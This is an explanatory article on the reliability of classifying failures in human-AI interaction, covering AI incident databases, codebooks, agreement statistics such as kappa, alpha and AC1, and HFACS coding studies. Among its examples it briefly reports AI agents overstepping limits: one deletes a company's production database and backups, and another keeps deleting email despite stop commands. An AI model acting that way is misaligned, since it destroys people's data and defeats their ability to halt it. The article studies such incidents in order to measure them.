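# How reliably failures in human-AI interaction can be classified

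## How failures are classified and how agreement is measured

Classifying failures in human-AI interaction means sorting incidents into defined categories according to what went wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system played some part in harm or near harm. Other industries classified failures first, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of aviation, where investigators sort accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Researchers now do something similar with AI, working mostly from public databases of news reports, and use the resulting counts to argue about what needs fixing.

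The counts depend on judgement, because an analyst has to decide what caused each incident. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six precedents that a language model had made up. One analyst could blame the lawyers, who did not check the citations. Another could blame the model, which gives real citations on some occasions and invented ones on others. A third might blame the firm if it had no procedure for AI-drafted filings. Each diagnosis suggests a different remedy.

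Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent coders (people or language models) give the same incidents the same labels. Researchers disagree about how high it can be and how much it matters. Some point to fields where trained coders agree well, some suspect that published agreement figures are too high, and some doubt that a single agreed label is worth having.

### From event to statistic

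An AI incident usually becomes public because a journalist writes about it. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository take submissions from the public and have people review them, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects news automatically. The repositories define an incident differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AIID includes an alleged "near harm", while the OECD requires actual harm. A self-driving car that runs a red light and hits nobody is therefore an incident for the AIID, which recorded one as Incident 8, but only a hazard for the OECD.

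An editor then turns the reports into a record, which in the AIID is a description of the incident with links to the news coverage. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who work on the database, describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* how hard it can be to decide what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty components entered the process, and the harm went on long after the accusations, since many of the children ended up in foster care. An editor could record this as one incident or as one for each family. With car crashes, press reports and investigations often group several accidents involving the same car model, without the detail an editor would need to separate them. The editor's decision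 determines how many incidents there are to count. Agreement statistics can't detect a bad decision at this stage, because both coders receive the same finished record.

Next a coder reads the record and applies a codebook, the written definitions and decision rules for a taxonomy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in unusual detail for failures of AI agents, systems that act with some autonomy towards a user's goals. The researchers selected 979 candidates from the 3,754 records in the AIID and AIAAIC, dropped 29 duplicates, checked the remaining 950 against their source reports, and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people. Two of the researchers read a random 200 of these and wrote a short description of what went wrong in each. They grouped the descriptions into candidate failure modes, then went back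 over the 200 cases more than sixteen times, splitting and merging the modes until the definitions settled.

One codebook rule separates failures that people could see but had no time to stop, coded "no timely intervention", from failures that somebody tried to stop without success, coded "intervention or handoff failure". The first code covers a coding agent that wiped a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The second covers an agent that kept deleting a Meta employee's email while she sent it stop commands.

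The two authors measured their agreement only after the codebook was finished, by independently coding 139 incidents, a fifth of the corpus. They divided the other 556 between them, so most incidents were labelled by only one person. Other teams had two people code a larger share of their incidents. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues had two coders train together on a tenth of their 499 incidents, code the rest independently, and discuss every disagreement. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two authors each annotated all 874 incidents then in the AIID.

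Coders need a rule for handling details that news reports leave out. Li and colleagues told their coders to imagine the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The coders did not know whether the dog could have been saved, so they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered significant harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, flags records that rely on such assumptions as "worst-case", so readers can at least exclude them.

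The last step is to count the incidents in each category. Jiao and colleagues found that "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design" was the primary failure mode in 146 of their 1,331 incidents, or 11%. They used that number to support their first recommendation to policymakers, that companies switch off features such as intimate roleplay and companion-style framing by default for minors. The AI Incident Database also publishes running totals, such as 283 incidents under "Malicious Actors & Misuse" and 261 under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", though software assigned those labels.

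These totals describe what reached the press, as both Wang and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues state. A slow harm, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, may never produce an event that a newspaper can report. The totals also depend on the repository. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AIID, and only six of those were in both.

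### Cause and harm

Some taxonomies sort incidents by what happened to people, and others by why it happened. The difference is easy to miss when one database holds both kinds, as the AI Incident Database does. Its *List of taxonomies* has three entries. The first, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harm and separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) classifies causes. Coders record the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that produced the failure. The third, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, covers both, with one set of codes for who or what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and when it occurred, and another for the domain of risk.

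In one case, a fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues code the harm as loss of life and the failure mode as overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design. Two coders are unlikely to disagree about the death, but they might well disagree about the failure mode, since the product reportedly also had no procedure for directing a user in crisis to help. Agreement on harms is therefore weak evidence of agreement on causes.

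Classifying failures by cause is also difficult because analysts must decide how far back to trace the cause. Jiao and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, look for the failure closest to the harm. In one of their cases, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police came and handcuffed him. They coded this as "general robustness and reliability failure". They mention that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded, but their count leaves this out because each incident gets only one primary failure mode. An analyst who started with the police response would have put the case in a different category.

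Neither of the two older AIID taxonomies covers the whole database. Paeth and colleagues found in 2024 that the CSET taxonomy had been applied to 214 of more than 750 incidents, and GMF to 188. Sidhu and colleagues don't consider having several taxonomies a defect, because each answers a different question. They argue that conflicting legal definitions do cause problems, because a legal definition determines who must report what.

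### Overreliance, inconsistency and unpreparedness

Three failure modes cover much of what goes wrong between people and AI systems, and all three are causes rather than harms. No published taxonomy seems to use them together, so they are best treated as working labels. Each has a rough counterpart in existing schemes.

Overreliance means that people accept an AI system's output or action without the checking the situation required. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling. A nurse who distrusts a diagnostic tool but accepts its answer unchecked because the ward is busy has overrelied, while a nurse who trusts the tool completely but still checks it has not. The definition is hard to apply because coders must judge how much checking was required. They may learn from a news report that nobody checked, but rarely how much checking a competent person would have done.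 Ibrahim and colleagues used the term "adequate" verification in their definition when they counted overreliance in the AIID, which leaves coders with the same judgement to make.

The published label closest to overreliance is Jiao and colleagues' "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". It combines a user behaviour with a design choice, so a coder can apply it to a chatbot that poses as a friend without deciding whether anyone failed to check its output. Wang and colleagues found "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency", which is a habit, in 54 of their 695 incidents. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement on one occasion, from dependence, a pattern that builds up with use. Some incidents fit both. One Tesla driver, for example, had used Autopilot for months and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes before a fatal crash.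 The A$440,000 report with invented references that Deloitte delivered to an Australian government department looks like ordinary overreliance, but Wang and colleagues give it as an example of "failure goes undetected". Anyone who used their dependency count as a count of overreliance would probably miss it.

Some classifications use broader headings. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) places overreliance under "trust miscalibration", which covers any mismatch between how much people rely on a system and what it can do. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses "failures of human oversight", which could include overreliance and many cases of unpreparedness.

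Inconsistency means that a system behaves differently in similar situations or over time, so people cannot predict it. Wang and colleagues' "accumulated behavioral drift" (56 incidents) covers change over time. Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned abusive within sixteen hours of release as it adapted to what users fed it. Over three weeks, customers talked a Claude agent running an office vending business into zero prices, and the business went broke. Different behavior in similar situations has no equally close match. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) mentions "automation surprise", an older term from automation research for systems that behave differently from what workers expect. The term is close, but it also fits a consistent system that surprises a worker who has misunderstood it. Coders will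 disagree about such cases unless they have a rule for them.

Unpreparedness means that people or organisations lack the training, procedures or means to handle a system's failure. The nearest category is Wang and colleagues' "intervention or handoff failure", with 42 incidents, in which somebody notices the problem and tries to stop the system or hand the task to a human, but the attempt fails. The Meta employee with the disappearing email belongs here, because she knew what was happening and what she wanted to do but couldn't do it from her phone and had to reach her computer. The fit is only partial, because the category requires a failed attempt. If a hospital's staff never learned to work without their AI system and so attempt nothing when it breaks, the hospital is unprepared by the working definition but falls outside the published category. Jiao and colleagues' "inadequate oversight"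 might cover it.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two coders, A and B, read the same 100 incidents and decide, without talking to each other, whether each one involves overreliance.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A says no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Percent agreement, written Po for "observed", is the share of incidents on which the coders gave the same answer:

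Po = (both yes + both no) / all incidents = (20 + 60) / 100 = 0.80

Eighty percent sounds good. Yet two people who say "no" most of the time will agree often even if neither is paying attention. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It starts from the agreement one would expect if each coder kept their own rate of yes and no answers but scattered them over the incidents at random. Here each coder says yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time, so the chance agreement Pe is:

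Pe = (A's yes rate × B's yes rate) + (A's no rate × B's no rate) = (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.70 × 0.70) = 0.58

Kappa is the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is negative when coders disagree more than chance would predict. Our two coders achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The correction for chance is large when a category is rare, which causes problems in AI incident data.

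The example also shows that coders can report the same total while disagreeing about individual incidents. Coders A and B each label 30 of the 100 incidents as overreliance, but they share only 20 of those cases. They disagree about half of the 40 incidents that at least one of them gave that label. This may matter little if only the overall rate is needed. But if an engineer wants to learn what the overreliance incidents have in common, a third of the incidents in the set will depend on who did the coding.

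Cohen's kappa works for two coders who both label every incident. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more. For each incident, it computes the share of coder pairs that agree, then averages those shares over all incidents. For the chance term, it pools all the coders' labels. Different people can label different incidents, but every incident must have the same number of coders.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of coders, even if some of them skipped some incidents. It can also give more weight to worse disagreements, so that on a severity scale "minor" against "fatal" counts more than "minor" against "moderate". With a suitable measure of distance, it can compare sets of labels. When two coders with similar labeling habits answer a yes-or-no question, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. For the table above,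 Fleiss' kappa is 0.52 and alpha is 0.53.

### What counts as good enough

The best-known scale for kappa comes from the biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. In 1977 they labelled values below zero "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set a stricter standard. According to Jiao and colleagues, he required an alpha above 0.80 for firm conclusions and accepted values between 0.67 and 0.80 only for tentative ones. The invented coders' score of 0.52 is therefore "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

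These bands are conventions. Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary, and 0.67 has no special mathematical significance. Still, the scale authors choose affects how a result reads. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.66 between a language model and human annotators as "generally considered substantial", while Jiao and colleagues called a nearly identical alpha of 0.67 for their failure modes "only moderate" and marked every finding that rests on those codes as provisional. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also compared the model's result with human agreement. Two of the researchers had reached 0.79 with each other on the same task, and they took that as the level the model had to match. This kind of comparison seems more useful than any fixed band because it accounts for the task's difficulty.

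### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is the extent to which coders agree on labels. High reliability doesn't establish validity, which is whether the labels are correct, because two coders can both attribute a failure to overreliance when something else went wrong.

Coders of AI incidents can easily agree on a wrong label because they share a source. In the bag of chips case, if the news story says that the AI mistook the bag for a gun, two careful coders will both write "robustness failure", and kappa will be high. Suppose an inquiry later found that a member of staff had looked at the image, seen that it was harmless, and had no procedure for calling off the police. Both coders would have missed the unpreparedness, and double coding could not have exposed the mistake. According to Wang and colleagues, neither the AIID nor AIAAIC records whether a checkpoint existed, how many actions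 separated the last human input from the harm, or whether anyone could have undone the result. These are among the facts a coder most needs to tell the three labels apart.

Coders can also agree because the codebook tells them what to assume. Under Li and colleagues' worst-case rule, any two coders should agree that the dog's owner suffered harm because the rule requires them to assume it, so their agreement is not evidence of what happened to the dog. To handle thin evidence, the GMF taxonomy instead has coders mark each label "known" or "potential", so readers can see which labels are guesses.

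Low agreement does limit accuracy, at least if each incident has one right answer. In the invented example, the coders gave opposite answers on 20 incidents, so one of them was wrong each time. That makes at least 20 errors in 200 judgements, so their average accuracy cannot be above 90%. It could be far lower, because they may both have been wrong on many of the 80 incidents where they agreed. Checking this would require better evidence than the coders had, such as system logs or an accident investigator's report, but the public AI databases are built mainly on press coverage.

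## The case that trained coders can classify reliably

The best evidence that people can agree on the causes of failures comes from accident investigation, and much of it concerns the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Shappell and Wiegmann built the system from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other military and civilian agencies (*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, 2000). At the time, an estimated 70 to 80% of aviation accidents were attributed to human error, usually with no indication of what kind. Shappell and Wiegmann compare this to telling patients only that they are "sick".

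Proponents argue that coders trained on clearly defined categories will classify the same facts the same way, even when they work independently. Counts of decision errors would then be comparable no matter who did the coding. Several studies have tested this, and most found respectable agreement, though it was higher for broad groups of causes than for specific ones.

### Four tiers and nineteen categories

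HFACS builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason didn't specify what the holes were, which made the model hard to use in an investigation. HFACS lists them as 19 categories in four tiers, from the people closest to the accident up to senior management.

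The first tier, unsafe acts, has five categories. Skill-based errors are slips of attention, memory or technique in practised actions, such as skipping a checklist item. Decision errors are wrong plans carried out as intended. Perceptual errors are mistaken responses to poor or misleading sensory information, such as misjudging altitude at night. Routine violations are habitual rule-breaking that superiors tolerate. Exceptional violations are serious breaches that superiors don't tolerate.

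The second tier covers preconditions for unsafe acts. Its seven categories are the physical environment, the technological environment, adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, poor communication and coordination, and fitness for duty, which concerns off-duty behaviour such as drinking. The four categories in the third tier, unsafe supervision, are inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations (giving people a job with unacceptable risks), failure to correct a known problem, and supervisory violations. The fourth tier, organisational influences, covers resource management, organisational climate and organisational process. Some researchers use 18 categories because they treat the two kinds of violation as one.

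Shappell and Wiegmann explain the tiers with examples that combine into a short accident story. An air force short of money cuts training. A supervisor pairs two inexperienced pilots and sends them at night into known bad weather. The pilots communicate badly, fly into cloud though authorised only for visual conditions, fail to scan their instruments, and crash.

A coder would work backwards from the crash. Failing to scan the instruments is a skill-based error. Flying into cloud is a violation if the pilots did so knowingly, and a routine violation if their superiors usually tolerated it. If the pilots had misjudged the weather ahead, flying into cloud would be a decision error. The poor communication is a precondition, the pairing is a planned inappropriate operation, and the training cut belongs under resource management.

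This one accident therefore gets five codes. Shappell and Wiegmann think that picking a "primary" cause is "fraught with problems", so HFACS coders label each causal factor separately. In the school weapons-detector case, an HFACS-style scheme could record both the false alarm and the missing human check. Because factors are labelled separately, most HFACS agreement figures describe how often coders agree about a single factor, which is easier than agreeing on the main cause of a whole accident.

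### The test with 125 coders

Early tests of HFACS used two to five coders and often involved its developers. The test with the most coders is in Ergai's (2013) dissertation, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, which Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) later published as a journal article under the same title. Both developers of HFACS co-wrote the article.

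The 125 coders were safety professionals from various industries who had just finished a two-day HFACS workshop. Each sorted 95 one-sentence causal factors from real accident reports into 19 categories, with five sentences for each category. They worked alone, and the workshop instructors never saw the questions. Two weeks later, 59 of them coded the same sentences again so that Ergai could measure how consistent each person's choices were.

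On average, two coders chose the same category for 69% of the sentences. Chance would produce about 5%, because there were 19 equally common categories. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67. When Ergai counted only whether the coders chose the same tier, agreement rose to 85% and alpha to 0.79. By Krippendorff's standard, the alpha for tiers is just below the level needed for firm conclusions, and the alpha for categories is barely high enough for tentative ones.

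Coders agreed with their own earlier answers more than with one another. Self-agreement averaged an alpha of 0.87 for tiers and 0.77 for categories, but individuals varied widely. One coder gave 99% of the sentences the same category both times, and another only 57%.

| Tier and category | Alpha between coders | Alpha with own earlier coding |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe acts** | **0.82** | **0.88** |
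| Skill-based error | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Decision error | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Perceptual error | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Routine violation | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Exceptional violation | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| **Preconditions for unsafe acts** | **0.80** | **0.87** |
| Physical environment | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Technological environment | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Adverse mental state | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Adverse physiological state | 0.63 | 0.68 |
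| Physical or mental limitations | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Communication, coordination and planning | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Fitness for duty | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| **Unsafe supervision** | **0.73** | **0.83** |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Failure to correct a known problem | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Supervisory violation | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| **Organisational influences** | **0.80** | **0.87** |
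| Resource and acquisition management | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Organisational climate | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Organisational process | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The coders did best when a sentence described something plain to see. When a supervisor heard about a leaking pipe and did nothing, 97% chose "failure to correct a known problem". When a tsunami flooded some generator rooms, 94% chose the physical environment.

The coders did worse when they had to infer what someone was thinking. One sentence described a forklift driver who underestimated a container's weight and tipped the truck over. Most coders (73%) called this a perceptual error, but 20% called it a decision error. They couldn't tell from the sentence whether the driver misjudged the load by eye or made a bad plan. Overreliance is likely to be hard to classify for the same reason, because it also depends on what the person was thinking, and reports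 seldom make that clear.

Coders also differed over how far back to trace a cause. Half classified a technician's lack of skills as a physical or mental limitation, but 31% blamed supervision or resource management, apparently because someone had hired the technician or failed to train them. They disagreed most about a ship's captain who had no merchant mariner's licence. Supervisory violation was the most common choice at only 22%, with exceptional violation just behind.

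Defenders can reasonably answer some of this criticism by pointing out that many disagreements stay within a tier, and so would not send an investigator to the wrong part of the organisation. Skill-based and decision errors, for example, both concern the person doing the job. Some mistakes also look easy to fix with better instruction. For example, 11% of coders chose a physiological state for a sentence that described a supervisor as "mentally tired".

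But better instruction may not be enough for the weakest categories. Five of them (skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violation) scored below 0.67 even when Ergai compared each coder's answers with the same coder's answers two weeks later. Some coders probably remembered their earlier answers after such a short gap. If they still changed them this often, the definitions or the sentences were probably too ambiguous.

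The overall result is fairly robust. Removing five coders whose answers differed greatly from the others' raised category alpha only from 0.67 to 0.68, and removing three sentences that contained more than one cause had the same effect. Among the 59 coders who returned for a second session, agreement with one another was almost the same as in the first, at 0.80 for tiers and 0.66 for categories, but agreement on fitness for duty fell from 0.73 to 0.61.

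The published article's highlights call HFACS "a reliable method", while Ergai describes the unreliable categories as a cause for "considerable concern". Both descriptions are defensible because the tiers were reliable but nine of the 19 categories did not reach even the tentative standard for agreement between coders.

### Air forces, hospitals and control rooms

HFACS also works fairly well outside the United States. Li and Harris (2005), in *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, applied its 18 categories to 523 accidents in the Republic of China (Taiwan) Air Force between 1978 and 2002. An instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist coded the accidents independently. Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across the categories and was above 0.60 for 14 of them. The study is useful support because neither HFACS developer ran it and the accidents span 25 years.

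In a smaller test, three coders from Oman, Taiwan and Britain classified 40 accidents that occurred in the Royal Air Force of Oman between 1980 and 2002. They read narrative summaries without the official inquiry's conclusions and had to find the causes themselves, so their task was closer to that of AI incident coders. The Taiwanese human factors specialist and the British aviation psychologist agreed on 94% of their judgements about whether a category applied. Their kappa for decision errors was 0.85, far higher than the workshop graduates achieved.

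The Omani coder agreed with them less at first. On decision errors, kappa was 0.44 with the specialist and 0.29 with the psychologist. About four weeks later, the coder classified all 40 accidents again, and kappa rose to 0.70 and 0.75. The researchers attributed the increase to learning, which is plausible, although rereading the same cases may also have helped.

Percent agreement is a poor guide to reliability in the Omani data, because many categories hardly ever applied. The Omani coder and the human factors specialist agreed about adverse physiological states in 95% of accidents, but kappa was slightly below zero. Organisational climate had a perfect kappa of 1.00, but this was based on a single accident.

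Hospital researchers have used HFACS to classify events they observed directly, with somewhat lower but consistent agreement. In *A Human Factors Approach for Identifying Latent Failures in Healthcare Settings*, Cohen (2017) had three trained analysts classify observations from two hospitals' cardiac operating rooms and a trauma centre. Kappa was 0.64 at both hospitals and 0.68 at the trauma centre.

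Coders can also reach high agreement with other schemes. For *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), two nuclear human factors specialists used a standard manual to code 59 events for procedure problems, interface problems and combinations of the two. Kappa was between 0.82 and 0.89. This was an easier test than Ergai's because it involved only three categories and two experts. Some disagreements still arose because an event description mentioned an interface fault without clearly identifying it as a cause.

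### What the agreement depends on

Training seems to matter a lot. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 peer-reviewed papers published between 2001 and 2014 and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Agreement was higher in studies that used more training, had larger samples, or stayed close to the original HFACS. Wiegmann and Shappell had created HFACS, and a published letter disputes how the review reported three of the papers.

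Training could have a large effect on agreement. Ergai describes a 2011 study of Australian military air traffic control in which coders taught themselves HFACS from a workbook. The researcher had already identified the causal factors for them, as Ergai did for the workshop graduates, but average agreement on categories was only about 35%, roughly half of what Ergai found. Training isn't the only possible explanation, since the coders and incidents also differed. Ergai's study can't isolate the effect of training either, because everyone in it attended a workshop. Isolating it would take an experiment that assigned similar coders to different amounts of training, which Ergai proposes as future work.

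Stable definitions are the second condition. In the early studies of military aviation accidents that Ergai reviews, kappa rose from 0.65–0.70 to 0.93–0.95, probably because the developers kept improving the definitions. Organisations often adapt HFACS to their own needs. The US Department of Defense, for example, has reached version 8.0 of its adaptation, according to Sluss's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*. When an adaptation adds new or finer categories, the agreement figures for the original don't automatically apply to it, even if the original definitions worked well. Most AI taxonomies are still at the stage where their definitions are being worked out. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their failure modes with only themselves as coders, so nobody knows yet whether newly trained outsiders could apply the definitions.

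The third condition is that somebody has already found the causes. The official report on the fishing vessel Katmai describes winds of 60 to 70 knots, waves of 20 to 30 feet and the crew's movements that night. Ergai reduced this to one statement, that the captain chose to continue fishing despite the forecasts and the ship's exposed position. The coders only had to label that choice, not decide whether it was a cause or look for others in the report. Ergai had also tested the statements on ten graduate students and rewritten the confusing ones.

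Ergai cites an estimate that agreement is about 10% lower when coders work from actual reports. The results from the two specialists in the Omani study suggest that experienced people can find causes and still agree on many of them, but those specialists were reading summaries of formal military investigations. People who code AI incidents usually have to find the causes in news stories.

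## The case that published agreement figures overstate reliability

Critics of HFACS research argue that much of the reported agreement comes from easy decisions. Coders readily agree that bad weather did not cause an accident on a clear day, but they agree far less about what did, and an overall figure combines both kinds of decision. Most of the evidence comes from Paul O'Connor's studies of DoD-HFACS, the version that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2005. It keeps the four tiers and divides their categories into 147 finer "nanocodes". Skill-based errors, for example, have six, including "checklist error" and "procedural error".

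### Easy rejections and disputed causes

In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) tested 123 US Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as safety officers, a job that includes helping to investigate accidents. Each aviator read an account of one real accident and marked which of the system's 147 codes had contributed to it. Fifty-eight read about a plane accident and the other 65 about a helicopter accident. They had practised with the system for two hours, and the exercise counted towards their grade.

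O'Connor scored agreement on each code with a statistic called r_wg, which compares the spread of the coders' answers with the spread that random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no judgement, where p is the share of coders who select the code, it is approximately:

r_wg = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25

The score is 1 if all or none of the coders select the code, and 0 if they split evenly. O'Connor treated 0.6 as acceptable, a score that requires about 89% of coders to give the same answer.

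For the plane accident, at least half of the aviators selected each of seven codes, ranging from "breakdown in visual scan" (78%) to "caution/warning ignored" (exactly 50%). None of these seven reached an agreement score of 0.6, and neither did any of the ten codes that at least half selected for the helicopter accident. Among the codes that most aviators rejected, 72% reached 0.6 for the plane and 88% for the helicopter.

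Averaging across all 147 codes almost completely hides the low agreement on the codes that aviators selected most often. O'Connor's agreement scores average about 0.72 for the plane accident and 0.75 for the helicopter accident, but the plane accident's average is only 0.10 for the seven codes that at least half of the aviators selected.

Part of the explanation is that many codes are easy to rule out. If weather, equipment and the crew's physical condition clearly played no part, a coder can dismiss 35 codes at once. O'Connor also blames overlapping definitions. The one for complacency, for example, mentions "an attitude of overconfidence", although overconfidence has its own code. The example is slightly awkward because 80% of the aviators selected complacency and 86% selected overconfidence for the helicopter accident. Both codes fell short of 0.6, but they scored better than most of the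 others that at least half of the aviators selected. However, O'Connor found that coders were less consistent about rejecting a code when it belonged to the same category as a popular one, as one would expect if they were choosing between similar codes.

The aviators often disagreed with experts too. Two psychologists with experience of accident investigation picked 21 codes for the plane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. For the plane, the aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on six codes and significantly less often than chance on eight. For the helicopter, they did so on nine codes and nine codes respectively. Two of the six plane results are doubtful, because O'Connor's other results show that most aviators rejected those codes. The experts settled their list by consensus, and O'Connor doesn't report how often they agreed beforehand, so some of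 the disagreement may be due to the experts.

This one study is limited evidence. Its threshold was demanding. In the helicopter accident, 88% of the aviators thought command oversight was inadequate, yet this scored only 0.56. The aviators also had only two hours of practice, while coders in some studies with better results received 10 to 16. They worked alone from a summary, whereas a board investigates a real naval accident.

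In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), 22 military officers classified information from an interview with someone involved in a dangerous aviation incident. The mean Fleiss' kappa was 0.75. The officers reached at least 50% agreement on 84.4% of the unselected codes, but on only 22.5% of the selected ones.

In *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, O'Connor and Walker (2011) divided 204 student safety officers into 30 mock investigation boards and gave each board the evidence collected after one of two accidents. Agreement reached at least 50% for 91.0% of the codes that were not selected, but for only 14.6% of those that were. Teamwork and fuller evidence evidently did not resolve the low agreement on selected codes.

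The percentages for selected codes may overstate how much the officers disagree. If a code counts as "selected" once a single officer picks it, every stray choice lowers the percentage, even when the officers agree on the main causes. But stray choices don't explain the low scores in the 2008 results, because those scores were for the codes that the aviators selected most.

### Rare categories

The same thing can happen with only two coders and one category. Suppose A and B read 100 incidents and decide whether each involved unpreparedness, which is rare in this set.

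| | B says present | B says absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says present | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A says absent | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 90 incidents, so percent agreement is 0.90. Chance alone would produce 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, which leaves a kappa of only 0.23. The reason becomes clear when presence and absence have separate figures:

Agreement on absence = (2 × 88) / (2 × 88 + 5 + 5) = 176 / 186 = 0.95

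Agreement on presence = (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 5 + 5) = 4 / 14 = 0.29

When one coder says that unpreparedness was present, the other agrees less than a third of the time.

The problem shows up in kappa, which for a single yes-or-no category can never be higher than agreement on presence. But averaging kappa across categories can still hide a weak one. If a taxonomy has 19 categories, and 15 of them have a kappa of 0.85 while four have 0.23, the mean is 0.72. An investigator who cares about one of those four learns nothing useful from the mean.

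Some statisticians think that kappa is itself misleading when a category is rare. Kappa assumes that coders could agree by luck on any incident. The statistician Kilem Gwet argued that coders really know the answer in most cases and guess only in the hard ones, so kappa subtracts too much. Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two possible answers, it is:

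Pe = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of incidents that the coders mark as present. In the invented case π is 0.07, so Pe is 0.13 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or 0.89. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement on the same 100 pairs of labels is therefore "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

The argument for AC1 is that kappa can fall even when coders' skill stays the same. Suppose two coders each detect unpreparedness in 90% of the incidents where it is present and correctly rule it out in 95% of those where it is absent, and that their mistakes are independent. Their kappa will be about 0.72 if half of all incidents involve unpreparedness, but about 0.41 if only 5% do. The coders are equally careful in both cases, so it seems unfair to call them less reliable in the second.

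Coders' labels become less useful as unpreparedness becomes rarer. When half of the incidents involve unpreparedness, about one in twenty of the incidents a coder labels as unpreparedness is a false alarm. When only 5% of incidents involve it, about half of those labels are false alarms. Kappa falls as the labels get worse, but AC1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

AC1 also gives high scores to coders who know nothing about the rare category. If A and B each labelled seven of the 100 incidents "present" at random, they would agree on about 87 incidents on average. Kappa would then be zero, but AC1 would be 0.85. This seems to disqualify AC1 as a measure of whether coders can recognise a rare failure.

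Kappa has a different weakness with rare categories because its value depends on very few incidents. If A and B had shared three of their seven "present" labels, rather than two, kappa would have been 0.39 instead of 0.23. A single incident should not change the assessment of a codebook that much.

Researchers can avoid this choice by reporting agreement on presence and agreement on absence separately. Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein recommended this in 1990 for cases with high agreement but low kappa, and the documentation for GATE, a text-annotation toolkit, includes similar advice. Wallace and Ross, who write about safety taxonomies, prefer sensitivity and specificity, the two detection rates in the example above. Calculating those rates requires a trusted set of correct answers, which incident researchers seldom have. Agreement on presence can be calculated from the coders' labels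 alone, and readers can judge how stable it is if the raw counts are printed next to it.

### Percentages that are not comparable

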